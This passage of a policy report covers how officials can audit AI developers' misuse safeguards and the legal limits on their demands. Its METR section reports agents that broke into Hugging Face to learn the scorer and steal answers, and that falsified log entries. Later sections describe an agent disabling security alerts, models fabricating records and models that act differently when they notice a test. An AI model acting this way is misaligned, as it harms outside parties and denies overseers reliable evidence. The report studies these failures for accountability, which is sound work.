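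Casper and colleagues argued that black-box audits can mislead because the results depend on which requests the auditor tries. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Their most important point for misuse controls is that black-box testers cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, since it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. The two positions are compatible. Testing a chatbot gives an official more than the company's written account, because it shows what the chatbot does, but it doesn't show why.

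| Access | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Dated rules, designs and decisions | Whether anyone followed them |
| Interviews | Reasons, unwritten habits, and which logs to ask for | Whether memory and self-interest have coloured the answers |
| Logs | What the system and its operators did, and when | Chats that never reached the system, and missing entries |
| The running model | Whether a harmful request gets through today | Which safeguard stopped it, and what would have happened last year |
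| The model without safeguards | How much each safeguard contributes | Whether the company keeps the safeguards on |

Access to the model without its safeguards is the most sensitive kind, but it lets auditors separate the effect of the filters from that of the model's refusal training. Suppose auditors send the same 1,000 harmful requests twice. With the filters off, the model refuses 900 requests and answers 100. With the filters on, only five answers reach the user, so the filters stopped 95 of the 100. A tester using the public product would see five failures in 1,000 and could not tell whether the filters or the refusal training had stopped the other 995. The difference matters when the company releases a new model that refuses less often. Auditors can also read the 100 unfiltered answers to judge whether they would have helped an attacker.

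*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access more finely than earlier work, by how deeply evaluators can reach into the model, how much the company tells them and how long they have. A company that discloses the minimum about its safeguards might only list them. One that discloses more would add the filters' error rates, so that evaluators can aim their tests at the kinds of request the filters handle badly. At the fullest level, evaluators test the classifiers directly and learn about internal safeguards, such as the rules on employees' access. Those rules would matter most to an investigator concerned about misuse by insiders.

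Time is often the tightest limit on testing. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week they can find obvious weaknesses but seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. However, longer access takes up more staff time at the company, may delay a release and gives more people knowledge that could help an attacker. An official investigating a past failure has no release date to meet, so the argument for haste is weaker.

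Outsiders' access still depends largely on the developers' consent, although the European Commission can now demand it. In September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* noted that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators.

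### What METR learned from OpenAI's logs

The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion is the best public example of what outsiders can learn from a developer's logs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published it in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the server that the agents had used as a message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

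The transcripts made it possible to work out why the agents attacked, which a record of network connections could not have shown. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs in it are impossible to break into by the permitted method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and, to a lesser extent, to steal answers. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. These findings concern the test's design as well as the agents, because setting so many impossible tasks predictably encourages cheating.

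Wijk and colleagues also checked whether their evidence was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. From the result, they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can support that conclusion because it would probably have included several untraceable messages if many senders had been missing. Government officials could run the same check on any large set of logs a company hands over.

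The check mattered because OpenAI had selected the transcripts. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that used the board but did nothing suspicious. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the board and found nearly 1,200 transcripts. The extra visits led the investigators to expand and revise their report significantly.

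Nobody could rerun the events under different conditions because OpenAI had shut down the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and agents had falsified some entries in about 7 percent of transcripts. The falsified entries that the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators acknowledged that they might have missed subtler ones.

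The investigators had six days to read millions of words, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They found that the agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and they could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. An attorney general's office that obtained logs on this scale would face the same problem, probably with less expertise. It could reduce the risk by having a model from another developer analyse part of the material and comparing the results.

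OpenAI also limited the questions. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data dated from 7 July onwards, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described the assignment as covering only that final week. The parties agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour and left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Readers therefore cannot learn from the report who approved turning off the classifiers for the test, or whether anyone objected.

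Readers on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also appeared, criticised these terms. One argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text and future access depended on its goodwill. Another replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back for more data. Redaction seems the lesser problem, because the investigators could state publicly whether a redaction mattered, and they wrote that none did except where noted. The narrow scope is more serious, because an investigator cannot assess evidence that nobody requested.

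The outside report and the company's own account are also not two separate confirmations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outsiders' work informed its analysis. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that document before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. Where the two agree, they may be drawing on the same logs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, before either document appeared, METR had urged AI companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

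### Models that recognise tests, and incomplete logs

Planted tests depend on a system treating them like any other request, which is becoming less safe to assume for the models themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that more capable models are better at spotting signs of a test, such as synthetic data or inconsistent replies from tools, and that a setting that looked realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. A model that notices a test may behave differently in it, so the result could be a poor guide to its behavior in real use.

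Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they notice a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). The models stated in their reasoning that they were under evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

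Results seem to depend on what purpose the model infers for the test. Models that correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for those that inferred it was about resisting malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially. Their matching of test cases to real ones was approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample.

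Other results point the opposite way. The blogger peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice called it very tentative. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

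An official should therefore be cautious about treating a failure rate in a test as the failure rate in real use. Tests are still useful for comparing models, since according to OpenAI, the models with better scores in Hsu and Arnesen's study also tended to behave better in real use. The gap between tests and real use should also be smaller for a simple classifier, which only scores text, than for a model that refuses requests or works as an agent. Where a company uses a reasoning model as a filter, auditors would need to check for this gap, and could do so as Hsu and Arnesen did, by comparing test results with a sample of real cases.

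Evidence of real cases comes from logs, which can have gaps that no person created. According to Infobae, OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents turned off security alerts after reading a user's instruction too broadly, and that the company's audits found models fabricating records without telling the user. These appear to be isolated cases, but the wider trend is towards weaker monitoring. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), published in May, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

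A week without alerts in a log may mean that nothing happened or that the monitoring was not working. To tell which, an investigator needs a separate record of when the monitoring was on, preferably from a system that the monitored agents could not reach. If the company has no such record, the absence of alerts is very weak evidence that the control worked.

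## Legal grounds for refusing or narrowing a demand

A company may lawfully withhold certain records, decline certain questions, and ask officials or a judge to narrow a demand that goes too far. These objections seldom defeat a whole demand, and they protect some records much better than others. For example, a company may be able to keep an email asking a lawyer about a failed classifier secret permanently, but it can almost never do the same with the classifier's log.

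### Relevance, burden and territory

Companies rarely win by arguing that a request is irrelevant, since *Morton Salt* requires only reasonable relevance. For an FTC demand, a court judges relevance against the commissioners' resolution, and their 2023 resolution covers AI products and services in general. OpenAI would therefore be unlikely to persuade a judge that the history of a misuse filter's threshold is irrelevant.

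An objection that a demand is too burdensome is more likely to succeed if the company has evidence. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), natural gas producers resisted subpoenas about their reserves. A federal appeals court held that recipients must expect some burden, and that judges should intervene only if compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder the business. A developer that called producing a year of classifier scores too burdensome, without evidence, would probably lose. It would probably get the demand narrowed if it showed that the export would occupy twelve engineers for four months and offered a random sample that would take a week.

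Alabama's request for the names of everyone who has raised a safety concern seems likely to be narrowed. OpenAI employs people to find problems through testing, so a literal answer might list most of its safety staff. The company could offer to name only those who made formal complaints, but the state would then miss an engineer who had complained only in a chat.

The objection to Alabama's territorial reach looks stronger at first because none of the sixteen requests in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) mentions Alabama consumers, and the one about harm covers losses to "any person" anywhere. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* called this the obvious objection. But the attorney general's office has said the investigation also concerns a risk to Alabama citizens, according to KQ2's *OpenAI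 subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI could argue that Alabama's courts have no jurisdiction over it, and separately that Alabama's consumer law does not cover a test run in California. ExxonMobil made the first argument against Massachusetts, but the state's highest court rejected it in 2018 because more than 300 service stations there carried Exxon's brands and the company controlled their advertising. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to people in Alabama, which is probably enough of a connection to support an inquiry into what the company told them.

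That connection also weakens the second argument. A safety claim on OpenAI's website reaches customers in Alabama as well as California, and records of a test in San Francisco can show whether the claim was true. The link is even closer for controls on customers, because if the company's reviewers apply the same criteria to every flagged account, a case file from British Columbia shows how they would have treated a user in Alabama. A judge might still narrow the request about harm to cover only losses with some connection to Alabama. The state could have avoided most of this dispute by asking how many Alabamians use ChatGPT and which safety claims they saw.

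### Communications with lawyers

The strongest ground for withholding a record is attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The company must prove that the privilege applies. In the United States, *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) extended it well beyond executives. Upjohn, a drug maker, had learned that a subsidiary might have bribed foreign officials, and its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire about the payments. The tax authorities demanded the replies, but the Supreme Court held that the privilege covered them even though many of the managers had no power to direct the company's response to legal advice.

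The Court added that the privilege protects what an employee told the lawyer but not the underlying facts. If an OpenAI engineer emailed a company lawyer about the monitoring alert of 27 June, OpenAI could withhold the email. It would still have to hand over the alert and the responders' messages to one another, and the engineer would have to answer questions about what happened.

Lawyers at technology companies also give a lot of non-legal advice. In August 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, considered whether a former Meta researcher could testify that in-house lawyers had pushed for changes to research findings. Federal courts in California look at the primary purpose of a communication, and Gonzalez Rogers said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which attorney-client privilege does not protect, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta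 judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She said she would consider each communication separately rather than make a blanket ruling, and found one document privileged because it contained only a lawyer's legal opinion.

Her view matters to AI developers because the federal courts in northern California would probably hear a dispute over an FTC demand to OpenAI or Anthropic. It could affect whether OpenAI can withhold records of its decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. OpenAI's investigators and its legal department both report to Jason Kwon, so lawyers may well have joined the discussion. A lawyer's view on whether the law required a report would be privileged. If the lawyer was only helping to apply the company's own referral test, the primary purpose looks much more like business than legal advice. Copying a lawyer into the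 thread or marking it "privileged" would not settle the question.

Staff can also lose the protection through the way they prepare their notes. Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a securities fraud case, used the free version of Anthropic's Claude to outline arguments and then sent the results to a lawyer. In February 2026 federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither the privilege nor the protection for work prepared for litigation covered them, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026). Employees of an AI developer probably draft a great deal with chatbots. Their notes might be more likely to be protected if they use an internal tool at a lawyer's request than if they use a consumer account on their own initiative.

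### Reports prepared for litigation

A separate American rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents that a company or its advisers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It can cover a consultant's technical report as well as a lawyer's memo. The leading cautionary case on relying on it for incident reports involves Capital One, a US bank.

In July 2019 Capital One discovered that an intruder had taken data on roughly 106 million people in the United States and Canada. The next day it hired a law firm, which engaged the cybersecurity company Mandiant to investigate and report to the lawyers. Customers sued and demanded the report, and in June 2020 a federal judge in Virginia upheld an order to produce it (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report*, 2020).

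The judge accepted that litigation was likely when Mandiant wrote the report. But to withhold the report, Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would not have written much the same one without the prospect of a lawsuit, and the evidence suggested that it would have. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services. It first paid for the work from a budget for "business critical" expenses and only later reclassified the cost as legal. The report also went to the bank's regulators, its outside auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department.

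OpenAI's arrangement with CrowdStrike after the Hugging Face intrusion raises the same issues, since OpenAI hired the firm to assist its lawyers. An official seeking CrowdStrike's findings should ask whether the two companies already had a contract, which budget paid for the work, and who received the findings. OpenAI has said publicly that CrowdStrike validated key findings, but that statement alone may not waive the legal protection. In its 2025 ruling against Meta in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the D.C. Superior Court distinguished publicly stating general conclusions from disclosing the protected communication itself.

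Routine audits of misuse controls have much less protection. A developer that reviews its classifiers every quarter would do so whether or not anyone sued, and California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of the safety framework. An audit the company had to carry out anyway would probably fail the test that Capital One failed.

Some companies have argued for a privilege that would protect honest self-criticism even when no lawyer was involved. A federal court in Washington recognised a version of it in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), which concerned staff meetings about patient care. Courts have been less receptive since. In *FTC v. TRW* (1980), a federal appeals court refused to let a credit-reporting company use it to keep an internal study from the FTC. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California ordered a cruise line to hand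 over its safety committee's minutes to a seaman who had slipped on a ship. The court said companies have good reasons to hold routine safety reviews even if an opponent might later read them. The same reasoning applies to a misuse audit, which a developer needs to run its product safely. A company that relied on this privilege against a government demand would probably lose.

### When legal advice shapes the evidence

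Attorney-client privilege does not cover communications that help a client commit a crime or fraud. In 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C. applied this exception to lawyers' advice about safety research, so the case is especially relevant to AI developers.

In the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers, Meta handed over four documents and then took them back, claiming they were privileged. In them, Meta's researchers relayed advice from the company's lawyers between November 2022 and July 2023, when a related group of lawsuits was under way. Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents in private. According to her order, the lawyers had advised researchers to remove findings that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings.

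The D.C. Superior Court needed only probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to further a crime, a fraud or other misconduct fundamentally inconsistent with the adversary system. Williams found probable cause because Meta appeared to have acted on the advice to obscure its potential liability. In October 2025, the court ordered Meta to produce all four documents.

Two judges in California considered the same documents and upheld the privilege. The federal court found that Meta had kept the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice, so nobody had destroyed evidence. It ordered Meta to produce those versions, which the plaintiffs could then compare (Berman, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, 2026). The court warned that it might decide differently if the earlier versions did not exist. When state attorneys general challenged the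 privilege again, the judge ordered Meta in May to produce the original of a slide deck but left the messages about it privileged (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026).

Business groups want the Washington ruling overturned. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that lawyers routinely advise clients on how to reduce legal risk, for example by telling an engineer not to write "this is negligence" in a note that reflects one person's opinion. Nearly all such advice makes a claim harder to prove, so a rule against "obfuscating" liability could remove the privilege from ordinary legal work. In July 2026 the city's highest court declined to intervene, saying it could do so at that stage only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the finding against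 Meta, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The court did not endorse the ruling, which does not bind courts elsewhere.

The Chamber makes a good point about breadth. California's approach is more precise and still gives investigators what they need most. Suppose a developer's safety team writes that a filter misses one harmful request in five, and a lawyer messages the team to delete the figure because attorneys general are investigating. In Washington, the company might have to disclose the lawyer's message. In California, the message would probably stay secret, but the company would have to produce both drafts, and an official would see that the figure had been deleted. If the company had destroyed the first draft, the message would lose its protection in California too. Alabama's instruction to supply every version of a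 document therefore matters at least as much as any dispute over the crime-fraud exception.

The crime-fraud exception will rarely apply to a report written after a control has failed, because advice cannot further a wrong that is already complete. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to apply the exception for that reason in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, an AI copyright case. The exception could still apply to advice to mislead investigators about the failure, because that would be a new wrong.

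### Running a safety audit through lawyers

A company that suspects a serious failure has good reasons to ask its lawyers to direct the audit. Staff may speak more freely to a lawyer whose notes will probably never reach a regulator, and the company learns its legal position before deciding what to disclose. This practice is legitimate, and it is often the responsible way to handle a question such as whether the company must report an incident.

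Protecting a report from disclosure can keep its findings from the people who need them. After the Capital One ruling, Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to limit the circulation of incident reports outside the legal department, and to consider whether they needed a written report. After a bypass like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, engineers need to know every route that skipped the classifier so they can close the gap, and the board needs to know why nobody noticed. A lawyer who wants to protect the report would prefer not to send the full version to either group.

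Some companies solve this by running two investigations. One team finds and fixes the fault and writes ordinary records, while another advises the lawyers. Capital One did something like this, giving the plaintiffs material from two internal investigations while contesting disclosure of Mandiant's. Two teams cost more, and staff must make time for both during an emergency. Capital One also complained that companies would have to avoid the consultants who knew their systems best.

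A privileged audit is of little use as a defence. If a developer tells a court that its lawyers' audit found the misuse controls sound, it usually has to disclose, in fairness, the other material it withheld on the same subject. The developer therefore has to choose between an audit it can keep secret and one it can show to a regulator, usually before it knows the result. For routine checks, secrecy offers little benefit, since investigators can obtain the logs and other facts either way.

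### In-house lawyers and self-incrimination in Europe

An email that is privileged in the United States may not be protected in a European Commission competition investigation. In *AM&S Europe v Commission* (1982), the EU's Court of Justice limited privilege in these investigations to communications made for the client's defence with an independent lawyer qualified in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the Court refused to protect two emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer that officials had copied during an inspection, because a lawyer employed by the company is not independent enough of it, even one who belongs to a national bar.

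The same limit excludes a developer's American lawyers. The Court has made these rules only in competition cases, but its reasoning would easily apply to the AI Office, which is also part of the Commission. A developer that expects questions from Europe would be wise to get sensitive advice from an independent EU lawyer. Giving an email to the Commission could also end its privilege in the United States. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the appeals court that covers California held that a company that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government loses the privilege against everyone else. The developer would argue that its disclosure was not voluntary because the Commission had compelled it.

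Companies have slightly more protection against self-incrimination in the EU than in the United States. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents, even damaging ones, but may not force a company to admit an infringement that the Commission has to prove. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, OpenAI would have to say when staff saw the June alert and what they did about it, but could refuse to say whether its risk assessment fell short of Article 55.

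American companies cannot refuse a demand by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because the Fifth Amendment gives that right only to individuals. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), Randy Braswell, the president and sole shareholder of two small companies, argued that handing over their records would incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court ordered him to produce them by five votes to four, but barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he had done so personally. An AI developer's head of security would likewise have to produce the list of people allowed to run models without safeguards, even if their own name was on it. They could still refuse to explain the entry if the answer might incriminate them.

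| Record of a misuse control | United States | European Commission, if competition rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier log | Must produce | Must produce |
| Engineer's email asking an in-house lawyer whether a gap in the filters is illegal | May withhold | Must produce |
| The same email to an independent EU lawyer, sent to prepare the company's defence | May withhold | May withhold |
| Consultant's report written for the company's lawyers | May withhold, unless the company would have commissioned much the same report anyway | May withhold only if written solely to get advice from an independent EU lawyer for its defence |
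| Answer to a question asking the company to admit that it broke the law | No right against self-incrimination | May decline |

### Demands sent as punishment

An official may not use an investigation to punish someone for speech that the First Amendment protects. The company has to show that it spoke, that the demand would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was the reason for the demand.

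The main recent cases involve Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements on X appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. Elon Musk threatened to sue, and Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, opened an investigation and demanded records under the state's consumer law. Media Matters sued Paxton in Washington, D.C. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, upheld an order that stopped Paxton from enforcing the demand. It also held that a Washington court had jurisdiction over a Texas official, which Regulatory Oversight, a law-firm blog, called part of a growing trend. An attorney general who sends a demand across state lines may now have to defend it in the recipient's home court.

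In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand for its budgets, its studies of digital advertising, and the data and code behind them, according to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025). That August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that the FTC likely would not have sent it without a motive to retaliate, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The appeals court voted two to one against suspending her order while the FTC appealed.

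The appeal never produced a final ruling. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters and two other organisations that track misinformation, after settling related claims against advertisers. Media Matters (2026) says that the agency promised in a May settlement never to send it a similar demand, and that the FTC was trying to avoid a defeat. The decision to block the demand was preliminary, and no appeals court has issued a final ruling on a retaliation claim against the FTC's civil investigative demands.

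The U.S. Supreme Court has made it easier to bring such a claim early. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a Christian organisation that counsels pregnant women against abortion, for the names, addresses and employers of many of its donors. Lower federal courts told First Choice to wait until a state court ordered it to comply. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), all nine justices held that First Choice could sue at once because the demand was already discouraging donors. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

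Earlier cases had gone against technology companies at this first step. In 2021, after Twitter banned Donald Trump, Paxton demanded records of how it moderated content. Twitter sued in California, and the appeals court held in *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022) that the suit was premature because Texas had not tried to enforce the demand. Those records closely resemble an AI company's records of its chatbot's usage policy and the staff who apply it. *First Choice* weakens that ruling without clearly overturning it, because it concerned donors to an advocacy group, who have unusually strong protection. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) advises that the decision may help other recipients of subpoenas, especially if a demand burdens speech.

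Nothing public suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic would now meet the test in these cases. Both companies lobby and publish opinions on regulation, so they have protected speech to point to, and the FTC's chairman has accused leading firms of wanting new rules to keep out competitors. But the agency can point to break-ins by the companies' models, which would have been a good reason to investigate even a company that had never commented on regulation.

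METR would have a better argument if the FTC sent it a demand after it had criticised the government or a company that officials favoured. Like Media Matters, it is a non-profit that publishes research, and a demand for its drafts and sources could discourage others from working with it. The argument for withholding the names of employees who complained about safety, which Alabama requested, falls in between. An employee who objects to a test is usually doing their job, so *First Choice* would apply only loosely. It would fit a request for the names of staff who had donated to a campaign for AI regulation much better.

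### Duties to write reports

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make a company say something. This argument does not depend on anyone's motive, and it mainly threatens laws that require new reports. Two 2024 rulings against California's attorney general, from the federal appeals court that covers the state, illustrate this.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these reports forced companies to take positions on politically contested subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail. California agreed in a settlement the following year not to enforce it.

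*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. The court found that the state was probably compelling businesses to give opinions about harmful speech and enlisting them as censors. The law let the attorney general demand the assessments, but the court objected to the duty to write them.

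A subpoena for an existing audit does not create that problem, because the company has already chosen what to say. The distinction is harder to maintain when an official demands written answers. Alabama told OpenAI to "describe in detail" its safety measures, which requires OpenAI to write something new. Courts have long required witnesses and companies to state facts under oath, so a demand to describe which filters were running should not create the problem either. A demand that OpenAI assess whether its filters adequately protect children from harmful ideas would be much closer to the report in *NetChoice*.

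Demands for figures can also be challenged. The California law that X challenged required counts of flagged posts, sorted into the disputed categories, and the court objected to those too. An official can reduce the risk by asking for numbers in the company's own categories. If a developer already flags accounts for planned violence, asking how many it flagged last month does not make it adopt the state's view of what violence is. Asking how many conversations contained "extremism" might do so if the company has never used the term. An investigator's demand is also easier to defend because it asks one company about a suspected violation, whereas the laws in both cases placed a standing duty on a whole industry.

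SB 53 is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than any subpoena, because it requires developers to publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. A company could argue that a statement about what its chatbot might tell a user is a statement about speech. California could answer that the risk of a weapon killing more than 50 people is a product safety issue and far less political than the meaning of hate speech. The state seems to have the better argument, at least for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Rules on manipulation or misinformation would be harder to defend. If a court struck down a duty to write a report, officials could still subpoena the audits that companies chose to write.

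### Federal efforts to displace state law

A company can also argue pre-emption, meaning that federal law overrides the state law behind a demand. CBS News reported that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and required the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered most burdensome.

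An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. That takes a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress, and Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and no federal statute appears to have displaced the states' AI laws since. In September 2026 California's governor signed two more AI safety bills, and the state's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. A bipartisan group of attorneys general has also urged Congress to regulate large models.

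Even a successful pre-emption claim might not stop the subpoenas. Alabama's demand rests on a general consumer law that applies equally to car dealers, and the 2025 moratorium would have largely spared such laws. A similar federal statute could end the states' power to require safety frameworks and incident reports but still let attorneys general ask whether a developer had deceived its customers. A suit to block a subpoena on pre-emption grounds may also be premature. Google sued Mississippi's attorney general over a 79-page subpoena about illegal content online, arguing in part that a federal law shields websites from liability for what users post. In *Google v. Hood* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the suit was premature because Google could raise its objections if the state tried to enforce the subpoena. *First Choice* makes an exception for companies whose speech or associations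 suffer in the meantime, but a claim based only on pre-emption would probably still have to wait.

The part of the 2025 order that bears more directly on misuse controls directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require an AI model to alter truthful output. A developer could try to extend this argument to a state's misuse rules, since a filter that stops a chatbot from giving accurate instructions for a bomb withholds truthful information. The argument would be weak, because a chatbot that openly refuses deceives nobody and an FTC policy statement does not bind the courts.

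## Keeping disclosed safeguards, trade secrets and user chats confidential

A developer that has run out of legal objections may have to hand over material it would never publish. Trade secret status rarely lets it refuse. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court noted that trade secrets have no absolute privilege, and judges normally order disclosure while limiting who may see the material. In 1985 a federal judge ordered Coca-Cola to reveal its formula, under tight restrictions, to lawyers for bottlers who were suing it. A developer's secrecy arguments are therefore mostly about who reads a record, where they keep it and whether it can ever become public.

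Trade secret protection depends partly on the owner's precautions. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a woman who sued OpenAI for taking ideas she had developed in its public AI tool. A federal judge in California dismissed the claim in January 2026 because she had shared the ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. A developer that shows outsiders its filter rules without a confidentiality agreement risks losing a trade secret claim for the same reason.

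### Confidentiality at the FTC

Section 57b-2 of title 15 of the U.S. Code governs what the FTC may do with a company's answer to a civil investigative demand. A designated custodian holds the material, and normally only authorised FTC staff may examine it without the company's consent. The material is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The exemption also covers what a company hands over voluntarily in place of a compulsory demand. When the matter ends, the company can ask for its documents back, but the FTC may keep the copies it made.

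Answers to an FTC 6(b) order get less automatic protection if the order is only for a study, because the company has to mark them confidential. If the FTC disagrees with the marking, it must give the company at least 10 days' notice before releasing a document, and the company can ask a federal court to block the release.

For records at most other federal agencies, companies rely on FOIA's exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made it much easier to use. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received from food stamps. Lower courts ordered the release because it would not cause substantial competitive harm, a test dating from 1974. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps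 it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is essential. Three justices would have kept a requirement of genuine harm.

A developer therefore mainly has to show that it keeps its classifier's threshold private, which should be easy unless it has already published the number. It doesn't have to prove that a rival would profit from knowing it.

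Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. The company cannot sue under the act, but *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) lets it ask a court to set aside an agency's decision to release its records.

### State and European rules

The Trade Secrets Act does not bind state officials, and the 42 states behind the June subpoena to OpenAI each have their own public-records law. California exempts the attorney general's investigative files from disclosure, and state officials who improperly divulge subpoenaed information commit a misdemeanour. New York protects trade secrets, but it protects other commercial information only if disclosure would cause competitive harm, a requirement like the one the Supreme Court dropped from federal law in 2019. Alabama's courts have recognised an exception for information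 that an official received in confidence. Florida exempts criminal investigative records only while the investigation is active.

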